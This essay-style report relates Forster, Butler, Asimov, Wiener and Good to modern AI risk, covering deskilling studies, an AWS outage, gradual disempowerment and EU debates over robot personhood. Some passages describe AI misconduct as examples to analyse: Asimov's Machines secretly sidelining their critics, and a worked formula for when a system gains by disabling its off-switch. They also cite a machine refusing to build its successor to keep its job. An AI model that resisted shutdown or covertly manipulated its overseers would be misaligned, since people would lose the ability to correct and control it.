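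The story is known for predicting screens and video calls, but critics have also written about its other themes. Chad Walsh's *From Utopia to Nightmare* (1972) discusses it as part of a wider shift from hopeful to frightening imagined societies. Alf Seegert's "Technology and the Fleshly Interface" (2010) concentrates on the body and on what happens to touch when people interact through a machine. The story strongly supports this reading, because Vashti and Kuno weep chiefly for what Forster calls "the sin against the body". Paul March-Russell's "Imagine, If You Can" (2005) focuses on love, time and the impossibility of utopia.

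These readings matter for the comparison with AI because they imply different remedies. If the trouble is that nobody could mend the Machine, spare parts and a good training college would have saved almost everyone. Forster clearly leans towards the other view, that the trouble is what the Machine had done to people's bodies and curiosity, in which case a Machine that never failed would only have prolonged it. But the collapse itself happens mostly through failures of maintenance, which engineers have studied.

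### Do people lose skills to automation?

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a system in which almost nothing happens. The skills they need to take over fade without practice, and they have to use them when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. A good automatic system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

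Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. In Forster's story, the "master brains" who understood the whole Machine have already died, leaving their directions behind. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Forster's society instead puts less effort into understanding the Machine the longer it runs well.

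Researchers have started to measure whether AI has this effect. The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

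Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The later group also included more men, and because men have adenomas more often, this should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

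There are good reasons for caution, and the *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a long list of the study's limits alongside it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. In the supplementary analysis, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI on, a smaller share than before they had any AI. This gap could be chance, or the doctors could have become less careful in general, but it is also what one would expect if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas.

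Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. If they were hurrying through a longer list of patients, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

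A larger trial from Norway did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
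|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting level. The trial is stronger than the Polish study because it planned its three phases in advance and compared each doctor's results across them. Its weaknesses are that doctors judged polyp size by eye and that some of the inexperienced ones performed very few examinations in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced group is also wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

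The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether, so a loss of attention might disappear once people know they no longer have AI to help them. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies and has little reason to favor either. The Polish study is closer to the situation just after Forster's Machine stops, while the Norwegian study is closer to testing whether people could recover if they had time. On present evidence, experienced doctors might do somewhat worse at first and then return to normal.

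Neither study covers people who, like Forster's characters, never learned to work without the machine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, which compared doctors trained with and without AI. They report better results in later colonoscopies for those trained with it, but they compared only six doctors. The trainees also had teachers who could do the job unaided, which nobody in Forster's world has.

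A real breakdown of automated repair shows how much difference such people make. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had a long outage in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports that the outage began with a hidden defect in the automated system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which other AWS services rely. According to AWS's incident report, one automated process deleted an address plan as out of date while it was still in use. This removed every address for the database in that region and left the system unable to install a new plan. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, compares the result to a phone book with no listing for the person you want to call.

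This resembles the failure of the Mending Apparatus in that the automation that should have corrected the addresses could no longer do so. But engineers found the fault and repaired it by hand. DynamoDB's errors lasted about three hours and the whole disruption about fourteen and a half, according to meetpateltech's summary, *AWS Service Disruption in US-EAST-1 Region*. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them. AWS also publishes reports on its major failures, including several earlier ones in the same region, whereas Vashti's committee would not tell her whether anyone else had complained.

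The comparison is reassuring only as long as there are people who can step in. Outages of this kind are rare, so Bainbridge's problem applies to the engineers too. A company that cut its staff after several years without an outage might not discover its mistake until the next one.

### Gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers to Forster's story in his discussion of what he calls enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning what keeps civilisation going. They had to, because civilisation would have collapsed if a generation had failed to learn it. Machines that could run civilisation would remove this practical reason for learning. Russell thinks that well-designed machines might recognise the danger and refuse to do everything for us, but that short-sighted people might want them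 to do it anyway. He therefore looks for a remedy less in engineering than in a culture that continues to value competence and independence.

Russell's argument is about people's abilities, but people could keep all their skills and still lose their influence if nobody needed those skills any more. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power and without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want. This is partly because people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems have never been able to function without human work and thought. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

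Most people have money to buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, the money will go elsewhere, and firms will produce for whoever receives it. A firm that insists on close human supervision of AI will lose business to one that does not, so even managers who dislike the change have reason to go along with it. People will also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take over, which will make the AI harder to do without. In Forster's story, people have already stopped learning the skills they would need to mend the Machine.

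Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about culture and the state. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves, that limit disappears. Governments have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed those citizens, and they would have less reason to do so if their revenue came from taxing AI companies. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence the state and public opinion before people can use the state to protect their place in the economy.

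People might stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, while they decide less and less. In a more severe outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", and think it could end in extinction. They also say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

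Kuno makes the central point when he tells his mother that people are only the blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". The Machine feeds people while it still needs them to tend it. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen to people once that need was gone. Čapek asks the same question in R.U.R. about a humanity that has grown idle and childless while Robots do its work, but in his play the Robots overthrow people by force.

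In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that societies do not slide into disaster with so little resistance. He accuses gradual scenarios of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe many loops in which one loss of influence leads to another, but none in which a loss provokes enough resistance to slow the process. Trade unions, voters and rival governments would respond to what they expected AI to do as well as to what it had already done. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He thinks conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI could change society drastically before any such system existed.

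This is a serious objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the likely course of events, but a weaker objection to the mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that losing influence in one area weakens resistance in the others. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is strongest early on, when the danger is still easy to dismiss. Forster's people rebelled once and lost. The story does not say why, but by Kuno's time people have nothing left to bargain with except their work on the Machine, and nobody thinks of withholding it.

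### What AI has that the Machine lacks

In Forster's story, one Machine supplies everything, apparently from one central power station, so people have no alternative when it fails. Today, several companies sell AI systems, and a customer who dislikes one can usually switch to another. But competition gives less protection than it seems to if the competing products depend on the same data centre, as AWS customers found in 2025. Competition also creates the pressure to hand over decisions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would not exist in a world with only one Machine.

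The Machine also has no real maintainers, only committees that forward complaints to each other and workers who each know a fragment of the directions. By contrast, AI companies employ engineers to find faults, and they lose money while a service is down. Forster probably exaggerates the danger of divided knowledge. No single person understands every part of a large cloud network, but specialists can repair it by combining what they know. The Machine goes unrepaired because nobody brings its specialists together until the air is already foul.

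Finally, the Machine is an old and nearly static technology. Its builders are long dead, and most of the changes Forster describes remove something. AI systems change within months, so the people who maintain them are more likely to have learned an outdated version than to forget how the system works. Constant replacement keeps these systems from wearing out as the Machine does, although any update may introduce a new fault.

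The breakdown in Forster's story therefore looks like a poor forecast for AI as a whole, though a fair warning for a hospital or power company that lets its last competent staff retire. The story's portrayal of life before the breakdown is harder to dismiss. An AI system that could maintain itself would spare its users a breakdown like the one that kills Vashti, but it would also not depend on them, and Kuno believes the Machine keeps people alive only because it depends on them.

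## How AI researchers took up the stories and changed them

Forster's Kuno fears that the Machine keeps people alive only because it still needs them. Nearly fifty years earlier, the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, had presented a similar idea as reassuring. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he predicted that machines would one day rule us and treat us kindly, because they would depend on us to build, feed and repair them. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who gave two of the earliest scientific warnings about thinking machines, both cited Butler.

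According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, Butler got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand. His letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing much faster than animals or plants. He argues that people, by choosing which machines to keep and improve, do for machines what natural selection does for animals, and he predicts that we will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He admits that machines would no longer need us if they could reproduce without help. He then abruptly calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people cannot give machines up, this proves they are already slaves.

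That last remark comes closest to Forster, because the danger it describes comes from people's own dependence and requires no rebellion. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since in a 1944 essay Forster named Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as an influence on him.

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his novel *Erewhon*, as he recalls in its *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901). The narrator finds a country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, because a professor persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race. In the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, the professor fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and doubts that it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense.

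He also argues that something can pursue its interests without being conscious in any ordinary way. His example is a potato in a dark cellar, which grows shoots towards the window and uses any earth it finds on the way. He imagines the potato's policy towards its neighbours as "what I can do shall be the limit of what I will do". It overshadows them because it needs light, without any hostility towards them. This is close to the reasoning behind instrumental convergence.

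It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was mocking Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of the specious misuse of analogy. Modern retellings tend to leave out the joke. In January 2025, Slashdot shared an Ars Technica article under the headline *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, although the machines treat us kindly in the passage Slashdot quotes.

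Turing took at face value the prediction by a professor in Butler's *Erewhon* that machines would take control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he supposed that machines could learn to think. He argued that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. We should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as *Erewhon* mentions. Turing leaves out that the professor's readers destroy the machines before any of them can take control. He also has machines improve by learning, whereas in Butler's version people breed better ones.

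### Asimov's answer to the revolt plot

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist who began publishing robot stories in 1940, had read too many stories in which a robot destroys its maker. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he traced this plot to *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* and objected that people put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, so they would build safeguards into robots too. He called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a mathematician at a robot company accuses a colleague of having it, then concedes that the fear is partly justified and is the reason for the company's main safeguard.

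The name "Frankenstein complex" is a little unfair to Shelley. If Victor's real fault was neglect, Asimov's engineers are doing what Victor should have done, and the novel supports their approach.

The safeguard is the Three Laws, which Asimov first stated in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. The laws rule out the revolt in *R.U.R.*, because a robot that follows them cannot kill its employers to win its freedom.

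Asimov then spent years writing stories in which the laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun's heat. They give the order casually, so the Second Law acts on Speedy only weakly. His makers have also strengthened the Third Law in him because he is an expensive model. As he nears the selenium he meets a danger, and the urge to protect himself grows until it equals the urge to obey. He then runs in circles and talks nonsense while the men's time runs out. One of them walks out into the heat, and the First Law overrides the other two. Speedy works as he was built to, but his makers had not worked out what would happen when two laws balanced.

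In "Little Lost Robot", staff at a research station sometimes work in mild radiation that is safe for short periods, but robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The manufacturer therefore supplies some robots without the part of the First Law that forbids letting people come to harm. An irritated physicist tells one of these to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, realizes that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it. The company weakened the safeguard because it interfered with work, which seems a more likely way to lose a safeguard than a mad scientist's pride.

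In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines manage the world economy, and small errors begin to appear in their results. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate, not malfunctions. The Machines are arranging minor setbacks to remove members of a movement against them from important posts. They have extended the First Law from individual human beings to humanity as a whole. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so they must protect themselves, even if this harms particular people somewhat. They keep this quiet because knowing it would hurt human pride. Calvin rather approves, though she concludes that mankind has lost its say in its own future.

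Asimov's Machines return us to the kindly domestication Butler described, but they look after people because their designers built in that concern, whereas Butler's machines do so because they need human labour. Asimov's version would therefore survive the day Kuno dreads, when machines no longer need people, while Butler's would not. But it depends completely on the designers having got the First Law right, and by the end the Machines have reinterpreted that law without asking anyone. They might be correct about what is good for humanity, but nobody in the story can check.

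### Wiener and the machine that does as it is told

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*, Wiener (1960) starts with Butler's prediction and the people who dismiss it. They assume that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, so its makers can always step in and change its course. Wiener answers with the example of a program that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener says such machines escape "the completely effective control" of their makers.

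This is a bit strong, because a man who loses at draughts to his own program can still switch it off. Wiener's better point is that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task before anyone understands what it is doing. The people supervising it may be able to stop it but learn too late that they should have. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls because they send back no information about where his legs are.

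The article also has a passage on slavery that could have come from a discussion of *R.U.R.* Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and completely obedient, but Wiener thinks nobody can fully have both. He does not mention Čapek, Shelley or Forster there. The stories he uses are Goethe's ballad of the sorcerer's apprentice, a tale from the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902).

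Wiener does mention Čapek in the book that followed, *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). He describes a kind of manager who is impatient with human beings and delighted to find a subordinate who never talks back. "Such subordinates are contemplated in Capek's play R.U.R.", he writes, then turns to the genie of Aladdin's lamp without mentioning that the Robots kill everyone. He is interested in the obedient worker the company advertises and in the manager who buys it, who can now do things that a human assistant might have questioned.

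Wiener's main example is Jacobs's story, in which a retired sergeant-major shows an English family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. The next day a man from the factory where his son works tells the parents that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. The mother has her husband wish the son back. Something knocks at the door in the night, and the father uses the third wish to send it away.

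In the story, an Indian holy man put the spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. Wiener leaves out fate and takes the lesson to be that magic works literally and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father wished for money but never said that he did not want it at the cost of his son's life. Wiener expects learning machines to be literal in the same way, so the danger he describes comes from machines that do what they are told rather than from machines that rebel.

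The tales do not fit this lesson as well as Wiener suggests. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* swears to kill whoever frees him because he resents his long imprisonment, which makes him much more like Shelley's Creature than a literal-minded servant. The paw in Jacobs's story seems malicious too, since £200 could reach a family in many ways and literalness alone does not explain why it comes in the cruellest. Wiener's own example of a bottle factory is less frightening but illustrates the lesson better. The factory's program is set for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of bottles he cannot sell, six months after he should have stopped production.

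### The war game worked through

Wiener's most serious example is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It has to learn from a war game, because people would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. The game needs a rule for who has won.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine compares two policies over many simulated wars. Its side wins 80% of the wars and loses 40 cities on average when it strikes first, compared with 30% and 5 cities when it waits. If a win scores 100 points and lost cities don't affect the score, striking first averages 80 points and waiting averages 30, so the machine correctly follows its rule and strikes first. This is Wiener's point that a machine will pursue victory even if it means "the extermination of your own side" unless the definition of victory includes survival.

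His remedy is to put survival into the definition, but how the programmers do this matters a great deal. Suppose they subtract a fixed number of points for each city lost:

| Points subtracted per city | Striking first | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |

Giving each city one point makes survival part of the score, but the machine still strikes. Its choice changes only when a city counts for more than about 1.4 points. As with Speedy, the outcome depends on the relative strength of two instructions, and nobody would arrive at 1.4 by thinking about what a city is worth. A flat rule against losing more than a few cities would be safer, but if every policy carried some risk of breaking it, someone would have to decide how much risk to allow.

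The numbers in the table are also far more reliable than any real planners would have. Wiener points out that there are no experts in nuclear war, because nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The planners would have to guess the losses, and armed services and missile companies have reasons to prefer low guesses. If they estimate that a first strike would lose 10 cities when it would really lose 40, then even at two points per city the strike scores 60 and waiting scores 20.

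Wiener notes that people usually avoid this kind of trap by watching how things go and changing their minds. He says he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He is less hopeful about fail-safe devices, which make a machine's breakdowns harmless, because someone must recognise a danger before designing a device against it, and a remote danger to the whole human race might go unrecognised until it was too late.

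### Good on taking science fiction seriously

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, developed a different part of the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. A 1962 version of the argument starts with a less intelligent machine. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could later build one equal to a human baby for many times the money, and one equal to a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it and ask it to design its successor.

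The best-known version is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than we can, and its successors would design better ones still. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good finds it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

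Good goes on to mention a story, without giving its title, as an objection to the intelligence explosion rather than as evidence for it. In the story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could improve itself bit by bit instead. His proviso that the machine tell us how to control it is weak, because we could rely on its answer only if it were already docile, and he does not explain how to make it so. In the abstract he nevertheless declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

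### Would the arguments stand without the stories?

A researcher may mention a story as decoration or rely on it to support a conclusion. One way to tell is to remove the story and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Turing does worst on this test, though he gives Butler only half a sentence. Without *Erewhon*, he has reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than we are, but none to expect that they would want control or be able to take it. He refers to Butler instead of giving such a reason. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning Turing gave in 1951, this time without a story. In it, he imagines that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, and that our species would still feel "greatly humbled". That is a much milder prospect than losing control. The stronger conclusion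 appears in the broadcast that cites a novel, but both broadcasts were short and meant for a popular audience, so one should not make too much of the contrast.

Wiener's argument holds up much better without its tales. If he dropped the monkey's paw, the genie and the broom, he would still have the bottle factory, the war game and the argument about speed. Anyone who has written a badly worded instruction can check his central claim against experience. The tales make the claim memorable, but they may also make it seem more sinister than it is, because in the darkest of them something wishes the characters harm.

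The modern case from instrumental convergence owes even less to fiction. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro asks what harm a robot built to play chess could do, and answers that it would resist attempts to turn it off. The reasoning takes one line of algebra. Let *V* be what the system expects to achieve if it keeps running, *p* the chance that someone turns it off first, and *c* what it would lose by disabling the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − *p*)*V*. If it disables the switch, it can expect *V* − *c*. Disabling is better whenever

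*pV* > *c*

Suppose a robot expects to win 1,000 games but sees a 5% chance that someone will turn it off before it wins any. The possible shutdown then loses it 50 games on average. If disabling the switch takes only as long as winning 10 games, the robot has a reason to disable it. The same reasoning applies if its goal is measured in theorems or bottles instead of games.

The formula also shows that the argument can fail if a system gives no weight to later games because it considers only its next move, or if it gives enough weight to obeying its owners to make *c* very large. People have to study actual systems to find out whether either condition holds, because a novel can't provide that evidence.

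Omohundro had argued that such systems would protect their goals from change and try to improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), adding that high intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with his own fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg so that the owl can work for them, before any of them has learned to tame an owl. The fable illustrates the problem well, but none of the book's premises depend on it.

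The test measures only whether an argument needs a story. A story can still lead someone to an argument or determine which dangers people think to look for. Marvin Minsky, the computer scientist whom Winner quotes on evolving programs, said that after "Runaround" came out he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. If Good was right to complain that hardly anyone outside science fiction was discussing machines that design better machines, then fiction kept the idea going until statisticians and philosophers took an interest.

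### Shelley, Forster and Čapek in recent writing on AI risk

Major texts on AI risk from 2025 and 2026 make almost no use of the three stories. They may allude to them in passing, but their arguments do not rest on them. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment closely resembles the first half of "The Machine Stops", but they argue from wages, taxes and competition between firms. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of researchers, discusses loss of control in terms of what systems can do in tests and how people might deploy them. The most prominent exception came slightly earlier, in 2019, when Stuart Russell used Forster's story to illustrate enfeeblement.

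Recent writers do use stories, but tend to write or choose new ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin the chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with their own parables, and the middle of the book follows an invented AI called Sable as it escapes and takes over. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, narrates an imagined race between AI developers month by month. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opens his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence.

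There are probably several reasons for this. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both distrust reasoning from stories, and people who want governments to act on AI risk have reason to avoid sounding like a monster film. The older plots of revenge and revolt also fit the modern argument badly, because it does not depend on the system having a grievance. An invented AI like Sable can have exactly the motives and abilities the argument requires. This makes Sable a clearer illustration than Victor's Creature but weaker independent support, because Yudkowsky and Soares already believed the conclusion when they invented it.

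## How the stories are used in politics, the press and public opinion

Legislators and newspaper columnists still use the old monster stories, though researchers who want governments to act on AI risk now mostly avoid them. The clearest political example is the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017. In its first recital, a clause giving reasons for what follows, Parliament cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot to show that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines".

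None of the four stories is about a machine. Pygmalion's creation is an ivory statue, and the others are made of clay or flesh. Parliament's own criteria for a "smart" robot include the absence of biological life, which rules out the Creature and probably the Robots. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a comment for technology lawyers, opened with the joke that one could not be sure "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

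### Electronic persons

Parliament wanted a way to pay for damage caused by robots, which had little to do with monsters. If a delivery robot kept learning after its sale and set fire to a shop, the European product liability rules of the time required the shopkeeper to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fire. But if the robot did it because of something it had learned while making deliveries, there might be no defect to find and nobody whose mistake explained the fire.

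Parliament therefore asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose new rules and consider options including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. A public register would give each robot a number, so that a victim could find the fund covering it.

The last option on the list, which became the famous one, was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The law already treats companies as persons in this sense. A company can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, though nobody thinks it has feelings. An electronic person would presumably have paid the shopkeeper out of its fund.

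Parliament was more cautious than the phrase suggests. It also stated that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human, and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. That rule fits *Frankenstein* poorly, because Victor taught the Creature nothing and so might bear little responsibility. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138.

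The French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans opposed the idea early on. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study commissioned by Parliament's own Legal Affairs Committee, she urged legislators to resist any legal personality "based on science fiction". She also thought the draft was wrong to mention robot consciousness and Asimov's Laws. The adopted recital on Asimov omits consciousness but keeps the laws, stating that they apply to designers, producers and operators because they cannot be converted into machine code.

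In April 2018 Nevejans followed this with an open letter to the Commission. More than 150 experts signed it, and it had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), a law blog at Utrecht University. The signatories said electronic personhood would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). In UP' Magazine's translation, they said that Parliament overestimated the most advanced robots, probably because science fiction and sensational press releases had distorted its view of them.

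Their most practical objection, as summarised in MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), was that personhood would let manufacturers avoid liability. If the robot's fund held €1 million and the fire cost €3 million, someone would have to bear the other €2 million. That could well have been the shopkeeper, because Parliament's list also included limiting the liability of makers and owners who paid into a fund. But Parliament could have limited liability this way without creating electronic persons, so rejecting personhood would not have removed the problem.

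The signatories also argued that the comparison with companies fails, because a company has people who direct it. They added that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights. Parliament had not proposed that model, so this objection seems weaker.

The charge that science fiction misled Parliament is hard to prove. Parliament's argument about damage that nobody can trace does not depend on the recital about Frankenstein's monster, and manufacturers' publicity may also have led it to overrate robots. *Frankenstein* in fact supports Parliament's critics better, because Victor could have escaped blame if the Creature were held responsible for its own crimes.

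The EU never adopted the proposal. The Commission left electronic personhood out of its AI strategy of April 2018, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU then moved towards holding companies responsible. Its Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and makes some technically complex cases easier to prove. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

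### Frankenstein on screen and in the opinion pages

Guillermo del Toro, whose film of *Frankenstein* came out in late 2025, encouraged the comparison with AI companies. In a clip played in WBUR's radio discussion *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, he says his concern is "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". He wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", and he calls Victor blind for making something without considering the consequences.

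The film also gives Victor a backer who is not in the novel, a war profiteer called Harlander who pays for the experiments because he wants to live for ever. Harlander could stop the work but has every reason not to, whereas in the novel nobody can stop Victor because he needs no one's help. Del Toro's version therefore fits the AI industry much better, since that industry runs on investors' money.

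Newspaper columns tend to use the story more loosely. The Mining Journal's *Is Halloween a time for Frankenstein?* (2026) suggests that AI may be a 21st-century Frankenstein. The columnist begins with a favourite film and dates the novel to 1810, six years before Shelley started it.

In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, an opinion piece for a Chicago newspaper, Patricca (2026) reads the book more closely. He argues that Victor's great failure was walking away from the Creature, not making it, and concludes, "We are Victor now." The 1818 text supports this neglect reading fairly well.

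The "we" is doubtful, because most people have never built an AI system and had no say in whether anyone else did. In the novel they would be closer to Justine or Elizabeth, who die because of an experiment nobody told them about. If everyone is Victor, the few people who decide what to build and when to release it have no special duty to act.

Forster's story suits a different kind of column. Writing in Tanzania's The Citizen in 2026, Jane Shussa says that people glued to their phones remind her of Vashti's room. She asks how to balance the use of technology before it replaces our thinking, and admits that she is using a machine to write the column. Her worry is mostly about habits, which readers can work on without waiting for a company or a parliament to act.

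### Does the monster distract from the makers?

Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish government minister, objects to the whole comparison. In *Have we lost control over AI?*, Garzón (2026) finds it odd that people who warn that their products might wipe out humanity also profit from developing them. He thinks this makes sense only if AI has become an independent subject that, like the Creature, has escaped its designer, and he denies that it has. He argues that AI acts through infrastructure, permissions and objectives that somebody chose, so if an engineer switches on a model capable of cyberattacks without limiting the damage it can do, the engineer is responsible.

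Garzón argues that a rich minority has always controlled AI, so humanity as a whole has no control to lose. He also thinks the talk of monsters helps sell the product, since a program that might end the world must be very powerful. He does not accuse the engineers of lying, and he considers many AI risks serious, including job losses, surveillance and dependence on a few American firms. He wants to limit the power of the people who own the technology.

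Garzón is clearly right that treating a product as an independent being, as electronic personhood does, might shift liability away from its maker. But the argument also wrongly assumes that a maker can't be responsible for something it no longer controls. A chemical company that lets a poison escape into a river is responsible precisely because it lost control of the poison. A warning that the tank might burst does not excuse the company, since it means the company could have known the risk.

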